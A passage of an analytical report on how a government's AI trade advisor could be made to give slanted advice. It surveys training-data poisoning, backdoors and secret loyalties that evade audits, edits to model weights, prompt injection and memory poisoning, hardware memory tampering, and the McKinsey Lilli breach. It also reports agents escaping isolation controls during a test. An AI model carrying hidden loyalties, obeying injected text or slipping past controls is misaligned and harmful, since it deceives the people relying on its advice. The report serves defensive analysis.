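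It isn't clear why size should help a planted command and hurt a planted preference. Perhaps clean training weakens a general preference because it covers many ordinary questions, but leaves a triggered behaviour intact because it doesn't include the trigger. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, a general preference for the exporter's steel might fade before the ministry received the model, while a behaviour tied to one tariff code would remain.

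For subtler behaviour in larger models, the best evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) used training examples that appeared to teach concise answers but also steered a model's sentiment towards a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They tried this on four models, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1. Banerjee and Aarne report that an AI judge given an exact description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. The resulting behaviour is close to slanted advice, though speaking warmly about a country is different from producing a ranking that favours it.

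Triggers have also become subtler. In MetaBackdoor, an attack devised at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, the trigger is the length of the input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples could be enough to plant the backdoor. A conversation can grow long enough to set off the trigger without anyone typing anything odd, so an advisor with such a backdoor might behave well on short test questions and badly on a long negotiating file.

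These results all come from the laboratory, but Banerjee and Aarne cite one case from outside it. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. Users could then get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that had trained on the text. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is accurate, one person can get text into a well-known model's training data and change what the model does, though the case doesn't show that he could have changed its advice on steel.

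### Editing the finished weights

Anyone who can write to the file that holds a model's weights can alter the model without touching its training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that such access might come from a stolen account, a compromised development pipeline or a storage system. Many organisations also run a compressed or adapted copy of a model that a third party has put on a public site, and whoever made the copy could have altered its weights.

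In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered a model with 8 billion parameters by changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using a technique they call Lazarus. The model then produced a planted command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger, and in none of the others. The edit was less reliable in a model with 27 billion parameters, where it worked in 51% to 84% of cases, depending on how many examples the team used to tune it. That model's scores on mathematics and computer tasks stayed close to the original's. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found the central idea of the technique on its own in February 2026.

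An edit like this can force only a few tokens of output, because each token takes up about one neuron. That is enough to attack an agent that can run commands, since a short command can fetch a longer program. The ministry's advisor only writes drafts, so the risk is smaller. One forced word in the right place might still tip a recommendation, because the model would go on to justify it, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. They mention a 2023 demonstration that is closer to the ministry's concerns. The company Mithril Security edited a model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

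*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examined a component found only in some recent models, a large built-in table of learned values from which the model retrieves a few entries for each piece of text. This table is part of the weights and is unrelated to the ministry's archive. The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, altered 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all in the part that feeds retrieved values into the rest of the model. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. The researchers assumed that the attacker could rewrite the file and that the victim would load it. The main body of the model was untouched, so an inspector who checked only that part would have found nothing wrong.

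Both results weaken Banerjee and Aarne's case for treating direct edits as a minor threat, because that case assumed crude edits. Lazarus does too little damage to show up in ordinary test scores, though comparing the weights with the originals would reveal it. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, told ITPro that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). He is right about how common such attacks are, but some people at the vendor and the cloud company can already write to the ministry's weights, and Lazarus shows that they would not need a training budget to misuse that access.

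### How real secret loyalties are

The backdoors above nearly all have a narrow trigger and a fixed action. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to encourage drastic action in favour of a particular politician, but only with users whose extreme views would serve that politician. The models had to recognise a kind of person and situation rather than a password. They encouraged such action in about 70% of the relevant conversations at all three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The behaviour appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the condition and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who could only question the models, and didn't know which politician to ask about, failed to find it.

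Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act. Under matched conditions, they also trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how much training data a secret loyalty requires. When their models did act on the loyalty, the answers were blunt enough to alarm any analyst who read them. A secretly loyal trade advisor would have to produce answers that an analyst could read without concern.

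Kwon and colleagues base part of their argument on this kind of proof of concept. If a company openly builds a loyalty into its model's published rules, customers, regulators and the press can object. Secrecy prevents those objections, so Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties need technical defences. They still consider the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which lets defenders test whether the model favours particular actors. Defenders can't narrow their tests this way for a model that has gone wrong by accident, because it might misbehave in any way.

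They also point to a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, and the individual was Elon Musk, who controls the company. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That could well be true. A model would learn from its training text that Musk runs xAI, and when a user asks for its opinion, it may use his as the nearest substitute without having been trained to. Deliberate training could produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. Training records and internal messages might, but xAI holds those. Grok 4 is therefore not a proven case of secret loyalty, which has to be put there on purpose, but an operator who relied on it for political advice would have had much the same problem either way.

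Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated" for a model that schemes on its principal's behalf across many situations without a trigger (the bottom right corner of the table). They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might acquire them in the near future. In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee bases his assessment of the risk on three conditions. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty without side effects that give it away, which Banerjee thinks is already possible or nearly so. The model must be able to hide the loyalty, which he considers the least certain condition. It must also have the ability and opportunity to do great harm. He expects this condition to be met once AI systems can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty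 on to its successors. He expects a serious risk "probably within a few years". Forethought similarly puts the threshold for catastrophe at AI that matches human experts in AI research (*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*).

Events since then have weakened the doubt about agency. Zeng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with some safeguards disabled, OpenAI's agents got past the isolation controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Agents that can do this can pursue an aim through many steps and around obstacles. But they were not serving a hidden principal, and favouring someone for months in work that experts read every day is a different skill. Nobody has publicly shown a leading model with a loyalty that both applies broadly and leaves the model free to choose its actions. Attackers may also find it hard to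 make such a loyalty last through a vendor's later training, and the evidence on whether planted behaviour survives is mixed (*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*).

Most of this debate is about coups and runaway AI research, but the ministry could be harmed long before either happens. Its advisor already drafts the minister's briefings, so it has the opportunity, and the harm would be a few skewed rankings. A secret loyalty that applied only to steel, and left the model some freedom in its phrasing, would be only a moderate step from what Lamerton and Roger built. Somebody with access to a vendor's fine-tuning could plausibly attempt it now.

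Concealment therefore matters most to the ministry. Banerjee is fairly hopeful about detecting it, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and a developer can monitor that text, a check that isn't possible with a human spy. This would help against a foreign agency or a rogue engineer. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* places the greatest risk with the leaders of AI projects, and if the principal is the vendor's chief executive, the staff who read the model's reasoning work for the principal. Crypto AG's customers likewise took their doubts to the company that was deceiving them.

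## Altering the instructions, data and machines around the model

Even if the vendor trained the ministry's model honestly and nobody has changed its weights file, the advisor can still recommend what the steel exporter wants. Its answers depend on the text it is given, and the analyst who asks the question writes very little of that text. The model also runs on a machine that the cloud company manages, and anyone who can write to the machine's memory can change the weights there without changing the file.

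### One question, from typing to answer

An analyst types, "Should we put a tariff on imported steel or negotiate a quota?" A sound study in the archive estimates that the tariff would cost domestic carmakers 400 million a year and the quota 300 million, so an honest answer would probably favour the quota. The exporter would prefer the tariff, because its mills' production costs are low enough to absorb it, while a quota would cap their sales.

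An attacker could also tamper with the analyst's message in the text box. If the analyst opened the advisor through a link in an email, the link may have filled in part of the message. A malicious browser extension could change the words after the analyst types them.

The serving software then adds the system prompt to the question, often fetching it from a database, along with any notes the advisor has kept from earlier conversations with this analyst. Anyone who can write to that database could add a line describing quotas as a last resort. The analyst normally sees only the question and the answer, and so would not notice the extra line.

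Next, the software searches the archive. It has already cut the documents into passages and stored with each one a list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. It turns the question into a similar list and gives the model the few passages whose lists are closest to it. McKinsey's Lilli worked much like this in early 2025. Jacky Wright, then the firm's technology chief, told The Stack, a technology news site, that Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword, re-ranked the results with a separate program and filtered them again before writing an answer with citations.

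An attacker who changed the quota's cost in the study from 300 million to 500 million would probably reverse the recommendation, and the new recommendation would be justified by the evidence the model had. Adding a second study with the false figure might have the same effect. A more careful attacker could leave every document alone and change the ranking settings so that the sound study ranks eleventh when the model receives only ten passages. An analyst who looked for the study would still find it unaltered in the archive.

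The model receives the prompt, notes, passages and question as one string of tokens and computes an answer with its weights. To save time, the server has copied the weights from disk into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and it uses that copy to produce the answer. Someone who changes the copy can lower the score of "quota" by three points, which cut its probability from 50% to 5% in the earlier example, while the file on disk still matches the approved one.

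The answer then goes back through the serving software to the analyst's screen. An attacker who controls either could delete the paragraph on quotas.

### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey's AI platform, Lilli, shows how exposed a system prompt can be, even at a company with plenty of money for security. McKinsey launched it in 2023, and its consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that more than 70% of the firm's 43,000 employees had adopted Lilli and were sending it over 500,000 prompts a month.

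CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing, and its account of the hack ends with an invitation to potential customers. Its founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack "clearly doubles as a calling card".

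On 28 February 2026 CodeWall's AI agent began looking for weaknesses in Lilli, without a login or inside knowledge. It found public documentation for more than 200 entry points that other programs could use to communicate with the system, 22 of which required no login. One of these 22 passed part of the text it received to the database in a way that let the database execute it as a command. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language that many databases use, and have known about it since the 1990s. CodeWall wrote that the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Price told The Stack that this had cost about $20 in AI usage.

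CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the firm's research archive. A thief would probably want the messages most, but someone who wanted to influence McKinsey's advice would be more interested in the 95 system prompt configurations in the same database. These covered 12 types of model and determined how Lilli answered questions, how it cited sources and what it refused to do. CodeWall argued that an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command, without releasing new software. Consultants would then have trusted slanted financial models or strategic recommendations because they came from the firm's own tool.

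Nobody has shown that this happened. Choda (2026) points out in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026* that CodeWall does not say it altered any prompt, and no altered answer from Lilli is known. CodeWall described the slanted advice as something a hostile intruder could have caused. That is plausible if the prompts were writable, because a model generally follows its system prompt.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. According to CodeWall, McKinsey closed the open entry points the next day and took a development system offline. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem "within hours". It also said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial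 Times that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". By this account, CodeWall had seen only the file names.

Outsiders could confirm little beyond the existence of the flaw. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, noted that CodeWall had published no screenshots or other proof. Its figures might describe records the agent retrieved or only counts of what the database contained. CodeWall wrote mostly about what it could reach, and McKinsey about what somebody had accessed, so both could be telling the truth. Kiledjian also questioned whether McKinsey's public policy on reporting security flaws gave CodeWall permission to explore a live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* uses "reportedly" and "allegedly", and lists only CodeWall's own post as a source. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread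 and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but it has not publicly confirmed them.

McKinsey's statement is also about confidentiality and does not mention the prompts. An intruder could rewrite a prompt without opening any client's file, so a finding that nobody accessed client data doesn't rule out tampering. Choda found no report of anyone except CodeWall exploiting the flaw. But Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years, and the firm would need records of every prompt change in that time to be sure nobody else had used it. CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian thinks this is too absolute, because a database can log such changes if administrators configure it to. McKinsey has not said whether Lilli's database was configured to log them.

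### Text that the model reads as an order

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an order, even though whoever wrote it has no authority over the model. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text only as text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A user can type an injection directly, but the ministry has more to fear from the indirect kind, which reaches the advisor in a document, web page or email. For example, an industry group's submission on steel might contain a line, invisible to human readers, that instructs AI systems to describe quotas as unworkable.

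In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that prompt injection is hard to stop because language models don't distinguish between data and instructions. CyberScoop quotes the agency as saying that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give its real instructions priority, mark outside material as data, or screen that material for suspicious text. The NCSC sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make. It thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection. The Record quotes its conclusion that prompt injection will remain "a residual risk".

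The NCSC therefore wants organisations to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf, and to limit the damage a tricked model can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency author's view that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

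Security researchers were no more optimistic in 2026. In June, a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OWASP's latest list still ranks it first among the risks of language models, although there have been few incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, concluded in an April report that targeted training helps but does not protect a model well enough.

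Most of the center's examples in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) involve theft or destruction. In the GeminiJack demonstration, instructions planted in shared documents and calendar entries made Google's workplace assistant send data to an outside server. In another, a malicious email entered an email assistant's retrieval store, and the assistant then wrote emails containing sensitive information and the malicious email's instructions. These effects are easier to demonstrate than a slanted briefing, and probably easier to catch, since data has to leave the organization. An instruction to play down quotas could enter the same way and would change only the wording of a draft.

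### Planted documents and poisoned memory

A planted document can mislead the advisor without containing any instructions. If the ministry's archive collects reports from research institutes, an institute that the exporter pays could publish a study with false costs for the quota. The advisor would find it, summarise it accurately and cite it. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none, and no part of the software would have malfunctioned. Whether this counts as a compromise depends on how the study got into the archive. It is an unauthorised change if somebody slipped it in under a false name, but only bad evidence if a librarian knowingly accepted it.

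The search also limits the effect to the attacker's chosen subject without any extra work by the attacker. A passage about steel quotas reaches the model only when somebody asks about something similar, so the advisor stays reliable on fisheries. Lamerton and Roger had to train this selectivity into their models. However, the planted study must outrank the genuine ones, and the model may detect that they disagree with it. An analyst who checks the citation can also see exactly where the false figure came from.

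Memory gives an attacker more lasting influence, because the advisor can apply a stored note in every later conversation. Companies have already tried to use this for marketing. Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies add a second request, asking the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools produce the buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to try this.

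Microsoft illustrates the danger with a finance chief who clicks such a button, forgets about it and weeks later commits millions to the cloud supplier that the assistant recommends. The supplier and the story are fictitious. Microsoft counted attempts to plant a preference but didn't count how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases nobody could reproduce behaviour described in earlier reports. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells both an assistant and security software that can search for such links. The study shows that companies are willing to bias other people's assistants, but not how often they succeed.

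An analyst at the ministry could ask for a summary of one article in March and, in June, get briefings that favor its publisher's figures. Microsoft adds that an assistant that treats a website as trustworthy may also give more weight to comments strangers leave there. This is one of the easier compromises to repair, because users can usually open the list of stored memories and delete an entry. But they have to think to check the list, and an entry that names a respectable institute as a good source on steel may not seem odd to anyone.

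### Changing the numbers in a running machine

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change a model's answers by altering its weights in a server's memory. In one test, the change greatly increased a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. CNN first reported the research.

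The Taiwan test is closer to what the ministry should worry about. Any doctor would see that the medical answer was dangerous, but a forecast that has moved from unlikely to likely looks like an ordinary judgement. CNN's article does not name the model or give the two probabilities. It also omits the altered model's performance on unrelated questions, which would help show how well the attack could stay hidden.

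The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach one of two small computers inside or attached to the server. The data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage the server remotely. The attack also requires certain security settings to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change the server's memory directly.

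These conditions are hard to meet but realistic. Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, described in a 2026 conference abstract how to bypass the check that Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU performs on its own start-up software, and how to attack the server's memory from there. Cyber Security News reported that in July 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in the same product, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could let attackers run their own code on it. Nvidia's security team examined a BMC software package common in modern data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. The ministry could do little about these flaws, because the cloud company manages the components and decides which protections to turn on.

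An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. The spokesperson said strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. Two independent experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that use direct access to memory. Eclypsium's contribution was to use this known method to change a model's answer on a chosen subject.

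Eclypsium has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers for tampering. The outside reviews make the company's technical claim more believable. They don't show that anyone has attacked a real advisor this way, and CNN's article mentions no such case.

Rowhammer attacks also change numbers in memory, but they exploit a physical weakness of memory chips. When a program accesses the same rows of memory cells over and over, electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. One flipped bit can matter a great deal. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the bit with the greatest effect on a number's size turns a weight of 0.0132 into

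0.0132 × 2^16 ≈ 865

A weight that large can swamp everything else in its layer. In July 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, the first such attack on Nvidia's GPUs (The Hacker News, 2025). It lets a malicious user tamper with other users' data on the same GPU, and it lowered one AI model's accuracy, which had been about 80%. Nvidia urged customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs many flipped bits.

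This is sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, and a ministry would notice that its advisor had become stupid. Two later attacks are more useful to somebody who wants to slant advice. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that in 2026 two research teams, working independently, took full control of the host machine by flipping bits in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards. With that control, an attacker could deliberately change prompts, documents or weights. The attacks work only if the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of memory an attached device can reach, is off, which is the default in the computer's basic settings.

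### The routes compared

The table assumes that the attacker makes one change and then leaves. Where the ministry's setup decides the answer, the table says so.

| Route | Access needed | How long it lasts | Who gets altered advice | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten system prompt | Write access to the place that stores it | Until someone restores the old text | Everyone whose advisor uses that prompt | The new text; also a log entry, if the database records changes |
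| Planted document | A way into the archive, such as a publication or email that it collects | Until someone removes it | Anyone whose question brings it up | The document, and often a citation in the answer |
| Poisoned memory | One click by a user, or a document that the advisor reads | Until someone deletes the entry | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | A readable entry |
| Weights changed in memory through the DPU or BMC | A network that reaches either component, with some protections off | Until the server reloads the weights | Everyone that server answers | None in the weights file; possibly some in the component's own logs |
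| Rowhammer | A program running on the same GPU; for control of the whole machine, the IOMMU must also be off | Until the server reloads the altered data | Users of that GPU or machine | None in the weights file; error-correcting memory may record errors |

The easiest attacks leave evidence that ordinary staff can read. A foreign intelligence service might still prefer them, because a false study in an archive looks like an honest mistake and is less likely to suggest espionage than a compromised management controller. The attacks on memory require more skill and leave much less evidence. Restarting the server would restore the approved weights but erase the altered ones before anyone could examine them.

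A restart doesn't help for long if the attacker still controls the DPU or BMC and can make the change again. Eclypsium reported in 2019 that attackers could plant code in a BMC that stays there after the operating system is reinstalled and the server passes to a new customer. If the ministry rents servers, it could therefore receive one that an earlier customer had compromised, load an approved model onto it and get altered advice from the first day.

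## How slanted advice becomes slanted decisions

The trade minister, not the ministry's AI advisor, signs the order for a steel tariff, and the minister is free to ignore the advisor's briefings. But most of what the minister knows about steel comes from those briefings, so whoever slants them can influence what the minister signs.

### Steering without authority

In the earlier example, a tariff would cost carmakers 400 million a year and a quota 300 million, and the exporter prefers the tariff. A slanted advisor could help the exporter using only true statements, so an analyst who checked every sentence would find no errors. The advisor could mention that the steelworkers' union supports a tariff, that tariffs raise revenue and that an old quota scheme was hard to administer, and leave out the two cost figures.

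The order of the options matters too, because ministers often read briefings between meetings. If the tariff comes first with a full page of argument and the quota comes third with two lines, a hurried reader may never seriously consider the quota.

A stated probability can have the same effect with a single number. Suppose the quota might provoke the exporting country into cancelling unrelated orders worth 500 million a year, and write *p* for the chance that it does. The expected yearly cost of the quota, in millions, is then

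300 + 500 × *p*

The quota is cheaper than the tariff as long as *p* is below 20%. If the honest estimate is 10%, the quota costs 350 and is the cheaper option. If the advisor writes 25% instead, the quota appears to cost 425 and the tariff looks cheaper, though most readers would call both probabilities "unlikely". Later events would hardly expose the false estimate, because a 25% forecast implies that the orders survive three times out of four. Eclypsium's Taiwan demonstration altered an estimate of this kind.

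The advisor could also leave out the quota. A reader would notice only if they thought of the quota themselves, which the steel desk would do but a new minister might not. If the ministry also lets the advisor sort incoming cables, the advisor affects which questions come up. If an embassy reports that the exporter would accept a quota, the advisor could file the report in a folder that nobody opens until after the decision. An analyst would then have no draft to edit, and the minister would never get a recommendation to overrule.

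### Hidden bias and open persuasion

A hidden slant can move people even when it runs against their own politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as mayors dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot (GPT-3.5) and then settled on a final one. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions that made it liberal or conservative, much as an intruder might rewrite an advisor's system prompt, and gave the others a neutral one.

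Democrats who talked to the conservative copy cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal copy cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The biased copies used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as the safety of citizens in one case and an equitable society in the other.

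About 54% of the participants who had a biased copy of the model said it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of participants who hadn't noticed. This is limited evidence that noticing bias doesn't help, because Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to notice it, and they say their sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing. They also measured opinions only immediately after a conversation of about five exchanges, with a model that is now several generations old.

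In a second task, on obscure topics such as a 1900 wildlife law, the neutral copy moved people in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals tend to support, and the liberal copy had no further effect. So an advisor that nobody has tampered with can also influence its readers, and an operator who compares a suspect advisor with a clean one measures the difference between their influences.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied open persuasion, where the other party plainly argues for one side. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that supported it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The team ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, counting a separate experiment on charitable donations.

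The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

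The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A ministry might benefit from requiring short briefings, although these also give the advisor a good excuse to leave things out.

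When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect a ministry that decides within days of reading a briefing, and the advisor will have written another by the following week. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The minister's situation resembles the budget experiment more than the debates, because a compromised advisor would pose as neutral. But the advisor would probably be a current model, like those in the persuasion study. Neither study tested a current model with a concealed slant, and it isn't safe to add the two effects together.

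### Wrong answers and who accepts them

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, can occur even when the advice isn't slanted and comes with no argument. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

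People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The measure is rough because it counts every change, including sensible ones after good advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were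 about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues think military training and teaching about AI may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and had volunteered for a small course bonus. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians were barely doing better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

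Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying they saw no reason to expect real operators to perform this task differently. The cadets did perform differently, so figures from the public probably exaggerate how often trained staff would accept a plainly wrong answer. But the cadets could see the aircraft, while a trade official has no guide that shows the right tariff policy and may have received much of the evidence through the advisor. Officials also have colleagues to ask and careers at stake, and they may use the same advisor every day for years. None of these experiments reproduced those conditions.

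Kahn and colleagues could measure only what people did when the AI gave wrong advice, which is a more serious gap for anyone worried about omission. Their design gave participants no chance to miss something the AI had failed to mention. The cadets' good result therefore does not show that they would notice a missing option.

### How many decisions change

Suppose the ministry takes 400 decisions a year with the advisor's help, and the advisor slants its advice on 5% of them, or 20. Suppose also that slanted advice raises the chance of the adversary's option winning by 30 percentage points. The expected number of changed decisions is

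400 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 6

These inputs are only illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time, and two of its rows use the rates at which people in the aircraft study followed wrong advice.

| Assumption | Expected changed decisions a year |
|---|---|
| As above | 6 |
| The advisor slants 10% of its advice | 12 |
| The effect is 18 points, as for the civilians | 3.6 |
| The effect is 8 points, as for the cadets | 1.6 |
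| Reviewers restore the honest choice in half the changed cases | 3 |
| The advisor slants only five decisions | 1.5 |

The effect of 30 points is the least certain input because it depends on how close each decision was. A slanted briefing may barely matter if the quota is obviously better, but it could settle an even choice. An attacker who can choose when to slant a briefing will pick close decisions, which reviewers will find hardest to fault.

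Six changed decisions would also be hard to see in the ministry's overall record. If the adversary's preferred options would normally win 30% of the 400 decisions a year, or 120, six more would make 126. But if the decisions are independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about nine in either direction. The ministry could see the pattern more easily in the 20 slanted decisions alone, but it has no way of identifying them.

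Slanting fewer briefings also lowers the attacker's risk of exposure. If each slanted briefing has a 5% chance of exposing the compromise, the attacker has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of slanting 20 undetected, and about a 77% chance with five. A foreign government that wants one steel agreement might accept an average of 1.5 changed decisions, since that agreement could be worth more to it than everything else the ministry decides that year.

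### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's 18 September report, which cites four anonymous sources. The other press accounts are also based on CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it.

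The error began when an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

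Commanders believed the report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had produced the report's contents and misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. In terms of the earlier inequality, discovery and correction took only slightly less time than the error needed to become irreversible.

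Nobody has alleged tampering, but a deliberately false answer could have followed the same route. The standard format probably helped the error spread, since a reader further up the chain saw an ordinary intelligence report and had no obvious reason to treat it as a chatbot's guess. Several people handled the claim before anyone checked it against the underlying evidence. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

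Rechecking the evidence worked because the cargo claim was false. It would have worked less well against a report that described the real cargo accurately but emphasized every suspicious detail and omitted the innocent explanation. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

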